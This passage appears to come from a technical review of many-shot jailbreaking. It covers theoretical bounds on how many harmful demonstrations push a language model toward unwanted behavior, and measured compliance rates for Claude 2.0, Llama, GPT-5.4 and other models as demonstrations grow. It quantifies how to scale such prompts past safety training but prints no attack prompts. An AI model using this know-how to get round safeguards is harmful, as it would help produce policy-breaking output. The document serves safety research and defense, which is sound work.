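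harmful demonstrations are enough to bring the model's expected harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within ε of the harmful component's.

Wei and colleagues make three assumptions. First, both components give any query the same probability, so only the responses count as evidence. Second, within a component, the response to a query doesn't depend on earlier demonstrations. Third, each demonstrated response is more than e^Δ times as likely under the harmful component as under the safe one. Each demonstration therefore divides the safe component's probability, relative to the harmful one's, by at least e^Δ, and multiplying these factors gives the bound. Because Δ is now a minimum for every demonstration rather than an average, the guarantee covers any set of demonstrations that meets the conditions, whereas Wolf and colleagues guarantee only that some prompt works.

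Both bounds use log 1/π instead of L. These quantities differ by 0.01 nats at π = 0.01, and by less when π is smaller.

Wolf and colleagues used experiments on Llama models, Meta's language models with public weights, to estimate that log 1/π lies between 18 and 30, which puts π between about one in ten trillion and one in 66 million. They estimated Δ at between 5 and 20 nats per sentence. The table gives their bound for these values with ε = 0.01, rounded up to whole sentences.

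| log 1/π | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 | Δ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Wei and colleagues' formula gives the same whole numbers in every case. The prior weight in the lower row is about 160,000 times smaller than in the upper row, but this adds at most three sentences. Reducing ε a hundredfold adds less than one sentence.

Screening the model's responses helps just as little. Wolf and colleagues also consider a developer who generates several responses and keeps the one with the best behavior score. Choosing the best of 100 adds log 100 nats to what the prompt must supply, which is again less than one sentence at Δ = 5. (They prove further results for prompts that begin with text encouraging good behavior, and for conversations.)

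### A test on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a post-trained model. Nobody can extract a component from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model on statements expressing the unwanted side of a trait, such as disagreeableness, and used the copy in place of the unwanted component. They then gave the chat model longer and longer pieces of text sampled from the copy and measured how much the two models' predictions differed.

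If the chat model is a mixture that includes the copy, this gap should start near log 1/π and shrink by about Δ with each sentence until it is close to zero. The measured gap was roughly linear over the first three sentences, and Wolf and colleagues fitted a line to it. The fitted ratio of log 1/π to Δ was 3, which puts the crossover at three sentences. They also generated 32 responses after each sentence of ten such texts and classified them by hand. The responses turned disagreeable after a similar number of sentences.

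The test's weakness is that it uses a fine-tuned copy in place of a true component of the chat model's distribution. For a true component, the initial gap cannot exceed log 1/π, because the mixture gives every text at least π times the probability that the component gives it. The copy is a separate model, so its gap has no such limit and can also reflect differences in vocabulary, subject and layout that have nothing to do with disagreeableness.

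The same problem affects Δ. Wolf and colleagues measured the evidence on continuations of only eight tokens. Twenty nats over eight tokens means that the copy assigned its own words a probability almost 500 million times as high as the chat model did. By comparison, a questionnaire answer that one component gives 99% of the time and the other gives 1% of the time provides 4.6 nats of evidence. Some of the 20 nats is probably evidence about style.

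The difficulty is clearer in a companion experiment, where Wolf and colleagues estimated Δ by using the chat model itself as the wanted component and comparing it with a disagreeable copy trained on text in a different layout. The gap stayed at around 20 nats or more per sentence as the text got longer, and the chat model kept responding agreeably. But if the copy had been a component of the chat model with a prior weight close to the estimate, two sentences should have been enough to make the chat model disagreeable. At least in that layout, the copy either was not a component or had a far smaller weight. The test therefore supports the general shape of the theory, an initial gap that shrinks steadily, better than it supports the values of π and Δ.

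### What the bounds assume

Both bounds hold only if π is above zero, meaning the model has a component that persistently behaves in the unwanted way. Giving every token some probability, as a language model does, doesn't guarantee such a component. For example, a model could give callous answers 1% of the time regardless of what came before, and no number of demonstrations would change that rate.

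Wolf and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that the training text comes from many sources, some containing bad behavior, so the model's distribution can be written as a sum over sources. This is a natural way to describe a pretrained model, but it is less clear what the components are after post-training has changed the weights.

As further support, Wolf and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a 7-billion-parameter model's internal representations of statements. Across 100 behaviors, it separated wanted from unwanted statements with 95% accuracy on average. The model evidently represents the difference, but it could do so even if its output were not a mixture of two persistent characters.

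The components must also be separable, meaning that the evidence per sentence never falls below Δ, however long the prompt. This is harder to satisfy than dividing the distribution into a better-behaved and a worse-behaved part, which is always possible. The wanted component contains every alternative to the unwanted behavior, and as demonstrations accumulate, the alternatives that predict them best gain weight within it. One alternative might be to be callous about strangers but kind about family. If only one statement in ten concerns family, nine out of ten demonstrations provide no evidence against this alternative, and the average evidence is a tenth of what it would be against a rule that differed on every statement.

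Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, treat the case of many components. They assume that pretraining text is a mixture of tasks, each with a prior weight above some minimum, and ask how many random demonstrations a model needs for its error to come within ε of the lowest possible error, with probability 1 − δ. They prove that this number is at most a polynomial in quantities that include log 1/ε, log 1/δ, the logarithm of one over the minimum prior weight, and 1/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the divergence between the target task and the component closest to it. As in the two-component bounds, the prior enters only through its logarithm, but this bound may grow faster than linearly in that logarithm. Wolf and colleagues built their proof on this one.

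The proof by Wies and colleagues still holds when the labels in the demonstrations are flipped at random, because the inputs are enough to identify the task. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that random labels barely hurt performance. The result does not carry over to unwanted behavior when the wanted and unwanted components receive the same queries, as Wei and colleagues assume. A request looks the same whether the response is a refusal or an answer, so only the response can distinguish the components.

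Wies and colleagues' guarantee also requires very distinct tasks. They assume that every component gives every token a probability of at least c₂, and their central lemma requires Δ_min to be more than 8·log(1/c₂), or larger still if successive examples are not fully independent. Since token probabilities add up to 1, c₂ cannot be larger than one divided by the number of tokens. Δ_min must therefore be at least about 37 nats per demonstration for an alphabet of 100 characters, and about 87 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A one-word answer to a shared query is unlikely to provide that much.

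The straight line −L + Δn depends on independent evidence. Real demonstrations overlap, and the fiftieth callous answer probably provides less new information than the first. Wolf and colleagues show that their argument survives if the evidence per sentence declines as a power of the prompt's length, provided that the total still grows without limit. If total evidence grows as Δ·n^(1−s), where s is the discount on later demonstrations, the crossover point becomes

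N* = (L/Δ)^(1/(1−s)).

With s = 0, this is the linear rule. With s = 0.5, the crossover is the square of the ratio, so a ratio of 3 gives a crossover at 9, a ratio of 10 gives a crossover at 100, and doubling L quadruples the number of demonstrations.

Bigelow and colleagues used this discounted formula for their questionnaires and varied L through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. In their theory, steering shifts the log-odds by a constant amount before the model reads any demonstrations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. This is good evidence that N* depends on L and not just on which behavior ranks first. It does not show that the dependence is linear, and steering may not change L in the way that training does.

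*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies the formula to a problem other than unwanted behavior, in which language models must infer which of several hidden structures generated their context. In this setting, the initial log-odds include a penalty for more complex hypotheses.

Finally, Theorem 1 concerns prompts that come from the unwanted component, and it promises only that one of them is good enough. For prompts drawn at random from that component, Wolf and colleagues prove a weaker result. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, a prompt should be longer than both

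(2/Δ)·(log 1/π + log 1/ε + log 4) and 4σ²/(Δ²δ),

where σ² measures how much the evidence varies from sentence to sentence. They estimated σ/Δ at between 0.35 and 1. For a 90% chance of success, this gives roughly 5 to 40 sentences instead of 2 to 8. Part of the increase comes from a cautious inequality in the proof. If the total evidence followed a bell curve, about 12 sentences would be enough even with the least favorable of these values.

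Demonstrations written by a person or by another model do not come from the unwanted component. They can still work, because a prompt works whenever it is sufficiently more likely under the unwanted component than under the wanted one. But an estimate of Δ from the unwanted component's own text is a poor guide to the evidence in those demonstrations.

### Lengths that are enough and lengths that are needed

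Wolf and colleagues' bound is an upper limit on the smallest number of sentences that works. If the bound is eight, some eight-sentence prompt succeeds, though a shorter one may succeed too and most eight-sentence prompts may fail. The theorem is therefore compatible with an experiment in which 50 random demonstrations fail. Wei and colleagues' bound covers every qualifying set, so the same failure would be evidence against it, but only if the experimenter knew that each demonstration supplied Δ nats.

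A lower limit on the number of demonstrations requires a cap on the evidence each one can add. If that cap is Δ_max nats, a prompt needs at least L/Δ_max demonstrations to reach the crossover point. Wies and colleagues' minimum token probability gives a very loose cap. If every token has a probability of at least one in a million, a demonstration of 30 tokens can add up to 414 nats, so the lower limit for overcoming a prior of 30 nats is a single demonstration.

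One-word answers give a more useful limit, as long as the queries carry no evidence. If the wanted component gives the callous answer at least 1% of the time, each callous answer adds at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, of evidence for the other component, however consistently callous that component is. Overcoming a prior of 9.2 nats therefore takes at least two demonstrations, and overcoming 30 nats takes at least seven, even if the demonstrations are carefully selected.

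For random demonstrations, a lower limit can also come from showing that short prompts from the two components are hard to tell apart. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) studies when a text becomes committed to one component of a mixture, using two length thresholds. Texts from the two components are almost completely distinguishable above the upper threshold and almost indistinguishable below the lower one. A prompt shorter than the lower threshold usually leaves the log-odds close to −L. For in-context learning, the paper shows under its assumptions that the number of examples needed to identify the right component does not depend on the length of the context. Finding the lower threshold requires a more detailed description of the components.

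They illustrate such a threshold with a problem from statistics. Each example consists of many random numbers and a response, which is the sum of a few of those numbers plus noise. The learner doesn't know which numbers count. If k out of m numbers count and the noise has variance σ², the threshold is

2k·log(m/k) / log(1 + k/σ²)

examples. With 50 out of 10,000 numbers and a noise variance of 1, this is about 135. As the problem grows, the change at the threshold becomes completely sharp. With a few percent fewer examples, no method can do better than chance at telling such data from pure noise, and with a few percent more, a method exists that almost never makes a mistake.

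The threshold in that problem is derived from an exact description of how the data are generated. Nobody has such a description of the wanted and unwanted components of a language model. For written responses, the theory therefore gives lengths that should be enough to teach the behavior, but no useful length below which demonstrations must fail.

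## How many demonstrations experiments have needed

In published experiments, teaching a language model an unwanted behavior has taken from about eight to more than two hundred demonstrations, depending on the behavior and the model. Most of these counts are far above the previous section's bounds of two to eight sentences. But the experimenters mostly drew their demonstrations at random, so a well-chosen set could be much smaller.

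### The first measurements

Anil and colleagues published the founding measurements in 2024. They tested five models of that period: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B. In the first of three kinds of task, the models answered yes-or-no personality questionnaires, including the psychopathy items described earlier. In the second, they answered ordinary questions after demonstrations in which an assistant insulted the user. In the third, they responded to requests that break AI companies' usage policies. For each prompt, the experimenters took demonstrations from a pool, shuffled them and added a new query, usually of the same kind.

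The questionnaires gave the clearest result. With about 128 demonstrations, all five models gave the psychopathic answer almost every time. Claude 2.0 adopted four other traits, such as narcissism, after about the same number. It insulted the user more than half the time after only about eight demonstrations, but it took 256 to pass 90%.

Requests that break usage policies needed more. The table gives the percentage of Claude 2.0's responses that complied with such requests in four categories.

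| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Anil and colleagues found that five demonstrations have no effect and that 256 work consistently. The table supports the first finding better than the second, since Claude 2.0 still refused most violent or hateful requests after 205 demonstrations. But the rates of compliance were still rising at that point, and the experimenters saw no plateau in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens. If the longest prompts were the ones with 205 demonstrations, each demonstration took about 340 tokens.

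Claude 2.0 showed the unwanted behavior half the time after about 8 demonstrations for insults, between 64 and 128 for discrimination, about 128 for deception, between 128 and 205 for illegal or regulated goods, and more than 205 for violence. The number needed can therefore differ by a factor of 25 or more within one model. We would expect this if training opposes some behaviors more strongly than others, but differences in how much evidence each demonstration carries could also cause it.

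The rates rise more slowly than the linear rule −L + Δn predicts. In the deception category, the log-odds of compliance rose by 1.3 nats between 16 and 32 demonstrations, by 0.9 between 32 and 64, and by 0.6 between 64 and 128. Each step added twice as many demonstrations as the one before, so under the linear rule it should also have added twice as many nats. Some of the slowdown may come from averaging over requests that differ in difficulty.

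A separate group within the team repeated the experiment on Claude 2.0 with its own code and 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The group measured a success rate of 31% at 128 demonstrations, near the bottom of the range in the table. Less resistant models need far fewer demonstrations. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, ten demonstrations raised the success rate on Vicuna, an early open-weight chat model, from 1% to 87%.

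### A power law

Anil and colleagues also measured the NLL of the unwanted responses. On all three kinds of task, the average NLL followed the same rule, a power law:

NLL = C·n^(−a) + K.

K is the floor, the value the NLL approaches as demonstrations accumulate. For a written answer, the floor includes the unpredictability of the wording, which no number of demonstrations can remove. C is the level, the NLL's distance above the floor after one demonstration. The exponent a determines how quickly the NLL falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the distance to the floor by 2^(−a), which is 0.71 if a is 0.5 and 0.5 if a is 1.

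When K is zero, plotting the NLL against n on log-log axes gives a straight line with slope −a. On the psychopathy questionnaire, the results for all five models followed such a line after enough demonstrations. If K is positive, the line flattens as n grows.

Behaviors seem to differ more in C than in a. The four categories of policy-breaking requests had similar exponents even though their content was very different. Changing the layout of the dialogue also shifted the line up or down without much effect on its slope.

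The formula breaks down with no demonstrations at all, since n^(−a) is infinite at n = 0. Anil and colleagues also tried a version that stays finite:

NLL = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−a) + K.

With no demonstrations, this formula gives an NLL of C + K. The NLL changes little until n is comparable to n_c, then declines much as in the original formula. This version fitted the questionnaire results better at small n, but Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameter could be the reason.

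The published curves are smooth partly because of how the experimenters measured them. When a model processes a prompt with 100 demonstrations, it computes a probability for every answer in the prompt, each given only the text before it. The experimenters could therefore take measurements at every length up to 100 from one run, and they used them all. Neighboring points on a curve come from largely the same text, which removes much of the random variation between them, but a different random set of demonstrations could give a noticeably higher or lower curve.

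### From the power law to a number

The power law can be solved for the number of demonstrations that brings the NLL down to a target t:

n = (C/(t − K))^(1/a).

A probability of one half corresponds to t = 0.693. The table shows how many demonstrations it takes to reach that probability when K is zero. The values of C and a are illustrative and were not fitted to a particular model.

| Exponent a | C = 20 | C = 40 |
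|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 830 | 3,300 |
| 0.25 | 690,000 | 11 million |

Doubling C multiplies the number of demonstrations by 2^(1/a). When the exponent a is 1, the number doubles, much as N* doubles with L under the linear rule for a Bayesian learner. When a is 0.5, it quadruples. At 340 tokens per demonstration, 830 demonstrations take about 280,000 tokens, which fits easily in today's million-token windows. The 3,300 demonstrations for C = 40 take about 1.1 million tokens, slightly too many to fit.

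The number of demonstrations needed also depends on the floor, K. With C = 20 and a = 0.5, raising K from 0 to 0.3 increases the number from 830 to about 2,600. If K is 0.693 or more, no number of demonstrations is enough.

Such projections are sensitive to small errors in the fit. In the same example, changing the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the projected number of demonstrations from 830 to about 270. An extrapolation to a thousand demonstrations from an exponent fitted on prompts of up to 50 is therefore likely to have a wide margin of error, even if the power law continues to hold.

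The target of 0.693 suits one-word answers. The NLL of longer answers depends on their exact wording, so researchers have to find the target by experiment. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* does this by comparing NLLs with judgments of the model's responses. On one set of harmful requests, inappropriate responses seemed to begin when the NLL averaged about 1.0 per token. The paper then uses the fitted line to estimate how many demonstrations would bring the NLL to that value.

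### Harmless tasks and larger models

Anil and colleagues also found a power law on six harmless question sets, covering logic, trivia and common sense, when they tested the pretrained model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0. They take this as some evidence that demonstrations override refusals through the same mechanisms as in-context learning in general. If so, it may be hard to prevent the override without damaging in-context learning.

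A shared formula only suggests a shared process, though, because different processes can produce a power law. Anil and colleagues' mathematical analysis of a simplified transformer gives two examples. In one, part of the attention layer averages a vector from each of n demonstrations. The variance of that average shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and so does the gap between the model's expected success rate and its limit. In the other, some of the attention goes to a marker at the start of the text, and the marker's share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Both processes give an exponent of 1, so knowing the exponent is not enough to distinguish them.

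On many tasks, larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given chance of success. All the models compared had gone through reinforcement learning.

Greater size makes unwanted behavior easier to teach in some cases, but it does not speed up every kind of in-context learning. Anil and colleagues also tested an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights. A formula with the same exponent for every model size fitted the results well on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and on a set of school mathematics problems. Larger models had a lower floor on these tasks but did not approach it any faster. The formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questionnaire.

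### A replication on Llama 3.1

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* found the power law again in 2025 on Llama 3.1 8B, a post-trained Meta model. One of its two authors, Nina Panickssery, also worked on the original study, so the replication is not fully independent. The test used 100 queries from each of several datasets, with 0 to 48 randomly chosen demonstrations before each query. Longer prompts kept the demonstrations from shorter ones and added more.

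Prompts with four demonstrations were generally ineffective, but the model was highly susceptible at the longest lengths, which were 48 demonstrations for most datasets and 28 for one. This agrees with the earlier finding that a handful of random demonstrations has little effect and dozens have a large one, although Llama 3.1 8B needed fewer demonstrations than Claude 2.0 had on policy-breaking requests.

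The fitted slopes were shallow. On the insult dataset, each doubling of the number of demonstrations lowered the NLL per token by at most 3%. Behavior can change a lot even when the average changes this little, probably because a few words determine whether a response is insulting, while the average covers every word. A shallow slope on written answers is therefore poor evidence that demonstrations have little effect on a model's behavior.

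### Results on newer models

The closest match among recent experiments is *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026). Dai and Patel tested four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B, Gemma 4 31B, and GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt contained between 4 and 128 randomly drawn demonstrations, some showing an assistant complying with harmful requests and the rest showing it answering harmless ones. They varied the harmful share and counted how often the model then complied with a new harmful request.

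Llama, OLMo and Gemma generally complied more often as the share of harmful demonstrations rose. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance rate stayed low at every prompt length, even with 128 demonstrations. Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI may have trained it to resist long prompts of this kind. The measurements from 2024 do not apply to every current model.

The harmful share had a statistically significant effect on the first three models with only four demonstrations in the prompt. This is consistent with the earlier finding that four or five demonstrations are generally ineffective, because each condition included 2,808 test responses, enough to detect a change far too small to count as overriding the model's training. Dai and Patel also counted every response that was not a refusal as compliance, even if it contained nothing harmful.

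In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) report success rates for recent commercial models with 0, 4, 8 and 12 demonstrations. They optimized both the demonstrations and the final query to make them more effective, so the counts are not comparable with those for plain demonstrations, and the success rates are well above zero even with no demonstrations. The results are more useful for showing how the success rate changes as demonstrations are added. The table gives the percentages for text prompts, and its last two columns give the changes in log-odds, in nats.

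| Model | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | Added by the first 4 | Added by the next 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8 | 29.2 | 35.7 | 46.9 | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3 | 37.6 | 40.1 | 50.5 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Kimi-VL | 21.6 | 43.5 | 50.2 | 61.7 | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 37.0 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 29.6 | 46.2 | 57.6 | 63.1 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 21.5 | 43.5 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 1.03 | 0.74 |
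| Qwen3-VL 30B | 20.8 | 40.6 | 49.3 | 60.3 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Zhang and colleagues explain their results with the two-component mixture from the previous section, in which each demonstration adds a constant amount to the log-odds. They fitted a curve of this form to some of their measurements, with the number of demonstrations as one of several inputs, and it predicted the rest with an average error of about three percentage points. This is a good fit over a narrow range, but the effect per demonstration was not constant. If it were, the eight demonstrations after the first four would have added twice as much to the log-odds as the first four did. They added less than the first four on six of the seven models, and only 1.4 times as much on Qwen3-VL 2B. In Dai and Patel's statistical model, the log-odds instead rise with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, so later demonstrations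 add less.

The larger Qwen3-VL models have lower success rates than the smaller ones, but they also start from lower rates. Over twelve demonstrations, the log-odds rose by about 1.8 nats on the two larger models and by about 1.5 and 1.4 nats on the two smaller ones. The difference is modest but consistent with Anil and colleagues' finding that larger models learn faster from demonstrations.

*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) reported that the rate of unwanted behavior on GPT-5.4 rose from 0% with no harmful examples to 94% with five. This count can't be compared with those from other experiments because the result also depended on the rest of the prompt. The same kind of examples had no effect when presented plainly.

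In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested mostly open-weight models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They found that success depended more on the length of the prompt than on the number of demonstrations, and did not rise steadily. In most other experiments, adding demonstrations also makes the prompt longer, so a rising success rate may reflect both more evidence for the behavior and a general weakening of trained dispositions in long prompts.

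Some evaluators instead measure resistance by how long they must work to overcome it. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that overriding one model's refusals took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting against particular kinds of misuse. These times can't be converted into numbers of demonstrations, but they suggest that resistance still varies as much between subjects as it did on Claude 2.0.

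### Random sets and the smallest set

The number of demonstrations used in an experiment gives only an upper bound on how many are needed. With 128 random demonstrations, Claude 2.0 complied with 51% of deceptive requests on average. At least one set of 128 must do as well as the average, so the smallest set that reaches 51% has at most 128 demonstrations, and it could have as few as one.

Failures with short random prompts are much weaker evidence. In the table for Claude 2.0, every percentage is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests each entry summarizes 256 responses. With four demonstrations, the model never complied with violent or hateful requests. But a pool of 512 demonstrations, about the size that Anil and colleagues used, contains 2.8 billion different sets of four. If 1% of those sets, about 28 million, worked every time, 256 random trials would still have about an 8% chance of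 missing them all.

The experiments thus don't show whether two or three well-chosen demonstrations would be enough, as the theory of an informed teacher allows. Their counts are better estimates of how many are needed when the person writing the prompt knows little about the model.

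## Why the measured numbers exceed the bounds

The bounds are two to eight sentences, but experiments have needed dozens or hundreds of demonstrations. Random drawing explains part of this gap. Another part arises because the linear rule assumes that every demonstration adds the same amount of evidence, Δ, whereas in the measurements later ones add less. Even a moderate discount can raise the number of demonstrations needed from ten to hundreds.

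### Two curves for one experiment

In the two-component mixture, the unwanted component's share after n demonstrations is 1/(1 + e^(L−Δn)). If we treat that share as the probability of an unwanted response, then

NLL = log(1 + e^(L−Δn)).

Far below the crossover point, the NLL is almost exactly L − Δn, a straight line. Far above it, the NLL is close to e^(L−Δn), which shrinks by the same factor with each demonstration. Under the power law that Anil and colleagues fitted, each doubling of n shrinks the NLL by a constant factor. The table compares the mixture with a power law for L = 10 and Δ = 0.5. The power law has no floor, and its level (9.5) and exponent (0.87) make it agree with the mixture at 1 and 20 demonstrations.

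| Demonstrations | NLL, mixture | NLL, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 0.00005 | 0.38 |
| 80 | less than 10⁻¹² | 0.21 |

Under the mixture, the language model fails to give the unwanted response about once in 22,000 times after 40 demonstrations, while under the power law it still fails about a third of the time. Measurements beyond the crossover point should therefore separate the two, but the NLL may have a floor. If the unwanted component gives the unwanted response only 99% of the time, the NLL cannot fall below 0.01, and this hides any smaller difference. The useful measurements lie between the crossover point and the floor, which may be a narrow range.

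Another test is to add up the NLLs of all the answers in a prompt. In an exact mixture, the answers' joint probability is at least π times their joint probability under the unwanted component. The total NLL can therefore exceed the unwanted component's total by at most log 1/π, however long the prompt is. Under a power law with an exponent of 1 or less, the excess grows without limit. With C = 2 and a = 0.5, the part above the floor adds up to 37 nats over 100 demonstrations and 77 nats over 400. A mixture could produce 77 nats only if π were below 10⁻³³, which is far smaller than Wolf and colleagues' estimates.

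The simplified formula exceeds this limit too, since its NLLs in the table's example add up to about 100 nats and the limit is 10. The NLL of an exact mixture starts much lower, because an answer that provides only 0.5 nats of evidence can't be very unlikely under the wanted component.

A power law that continued indefinitely with such an exponent would rule out a mixture of two components, but not Bayesian learning in general. A Bayesian learner estimating a continuous quantity, such as the bias of a coin, weighs infinitely many possibilities. Its excess NLL falls roughly as 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1.

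### A Bayesian law with an efficiency term

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived the exact curve and fitted it to data. Suppose the unwanted component gives each demonstrated answer a probability of P₊, and the wanted component gives it P₋. After n demonstrations, the components' weights are proportional to π·P₊ⁿ and (1−π)·P₋ⁿ. The probability of the next unwanted answer is the weighted average of P₊ and P₋:

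[π·P₊^(n+1) + (1−π)·P₋^(n+1)] / [π·P₊^n + (1−π)·P₋^n].

The derivation treats all demonstrations as identical. Real ones contain several tokens and differ in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues replace n with κn, where κ is a fitted coefficient that they call the efficiency of in-context learning. The evidence per demonstration is then

Δ = κ·log(P₊/P₋).

A κ below 1 weakens every demonstration by the same factor, so the evidence still grows linearly and the crossover point is still L/Δ. On the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, κ was 0.064 for the psychopathy questionnaire, 0.067 for one on Machiavellianism, 0.026 for one on narcissism and 0.035 for harmful requests. At these rates, it takes between 15 and 39 demonstrations to equal one full Bayesian update. If each sentence in the bounds were one such update, two to eight sentences would become roughly 30 to 310 demonstrations,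 which is about the range that experiments have found.

This quantifies the shortfall but doesn't explain it. The data also may not determine κ very well. When P₋ is small, the curve depends almost entirely on π, P₊ and the product κ·log(P₊/P₋), so a larger κ with a larger P₋ fits the data nearly as well.

Arora and colleagues tested the law under controlled conditions by training small language models from scratch on artificial documents. Each document came from one of five random processes, which the models had to infer from the examples. The researchers compared the Bayesian law with the power law, the "bounded" power law, which stays finite at n = 0, and a logistic curve that levels off at both ends. They then fitted the same four laws to seven post-trained models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. The table gives the typical error in the predicted probability as a fraction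 of the average probability.

| Law | Artificial data, whole curve | Predicted from the first 5% | Predicted from the first 10% | Seven real models, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.163 |
| Power | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.061 | 0.160 |

All four laws fit the complete curves about equally well. The Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest of the curve from its first 5%, but the power law was slightly better from the first 10%. The Bayesian law's lead also depended on forcing some of the probabilities to be equal, which Arora and colleagues did to keep the number of parameters down. When they left all of the probabilities free, the error in predicting from the first 5% rose to 0.182, the worst of any law.

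A better argument for the Bayesian law is that its parameters made sense on the artificial data. The fitted prior weights were roughly equal, as expected, because the five processes had generated equal shares of the training documents. κ also rose with the length of the examples.

On the real models, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant, but the logistic curve had a significantly lower error than the Bayesian law. The ranking also varied with the model. On the psychopathy questionnaire, the Bayesian law had the largest error of the four on Llama 3.1 8B (0.015, against 0.014 for the power law), but on the 405-billion-weight model the power law had a larger error than the Bayesian law (0.018 against 0.010). Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with a Bayesian account, but don't claim to have proved it.

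### A test on held-out configurations

Evidence also grows linearly with the number of demonstrations in the law that Zhang and colleagues tested on held-out measurements in September 2026. In this law, the log-odds of success are a constant plus one term each for the number of harmful demonstrations, their share of the prompt, the strength of the optimization applied to them, and the number of harm categories they cover. The root-mean-square error was 3.5 percentage points overall and similar for prompts with images (3.7), text (3.5) or both (3.4).

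The good fit is only weak evidence for the theory behind the law, because the reported errors are not compared with those of any alternative. The fitted formula also departs from the theory by adding the harmful share and the number of demonstrations as separate terms instead of multiplying them.

These data also don't show whether later demonstrations count for less, because a ceiling on the success rate can produce the same pattern. With image prompts on Qwen3-VL 8B, the success rate rose from 26% with no demonstrations to 49% with four, 58% with eight and 65% with twelve. The log-odds rose by 1.00, 0.34 and 0.31 nats, which suggests a decline. But if even the unwanted component succeeds only 70% of the time, because some of its responses are harmless, dividing each rate by 0.7 gives an estimate of that component's share. The log-odds of that share rise by 1.4, 0.7 and 1.0 nats, with no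 clear decline.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two components inside Qwen3-VL 8B. They collected the model's internal representations under different prompts and tried grouping them into one to four clusters. A standard criterion that penalizes extra clusters favored two. Two clusters would fit a model with a safe and a harmful mode, but the prompts also differed in content, which could produce separate clusters too.

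### A discount that grows with the prompt

The discount s that Bigelow and colleagues use gets stronger as demonstrations accumulate. Without steering, their formula is

log-odds = b + γ·n^(1−s),

where b is −L and γ is the evidence from the first demonstration. If s is 0.5, the hundredth adds only about a twentieth as much as the first.

The formula was fitted to average behavior at 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 demonstrations, with an added term for steering. For steering strengths left out of the fit, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 on Gemma 2 9B. The correlation was 0.96 for the task with swapped sentiment labels and 0.87 for traits that the model already leaned toward.

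The correlations are high, but the test holds out steering strengths rather than prompt lengths, so it doesn't show that the formula can predict the effect of longer prompts. High correlations are also easy to get here, because the curves all rise from near 0 to near 1 and any S-shaped formula with a few adjustable numbers would correlate well with them. The pattern breaks down under strong steering, where the model's answers drift toward 50% for each option.

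The formula describes the discount but doesn't explain where it comes from. Bigelow and colleagues start from the observed power law for the NLL. They sum the NLL above the floor over n demonstrations and treat the total, which is proportional to n^(1−a), as the accumulated evidence. The discount s is therefore just the power law's exponent a.

The formula also doesn't reproduce the power law it was derived from. With L = 10, s = 0.5 and a crossover at 20 demonstrations, it gives an NLL of 0.016 at 40 demonstrations and 0.00005 at 80, while the power law in the first table gives 0.38 and 0.21. The formula can still summarize behavior well near the crossover, where the probability changes fastest.

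### What a stronger disposition would cost

In this notation, the crossover point is

N* = (|b|/γ)^(1/(1−s)).

For |b| = 20 and γ = 2, N* is 10 with no discount, 100 with s = 0.5 and about 2,150 with s = 0.7. The same calculation closes much of the gap between the bounds and the experiments. Wolf and colleagues' fitted ratio of 3 becomes 9 with s = 0.5 and 39 with s = 0.7. The largest ratio their estimates allow, 30/5 = 6, becomes 36 and about 390, respectively.

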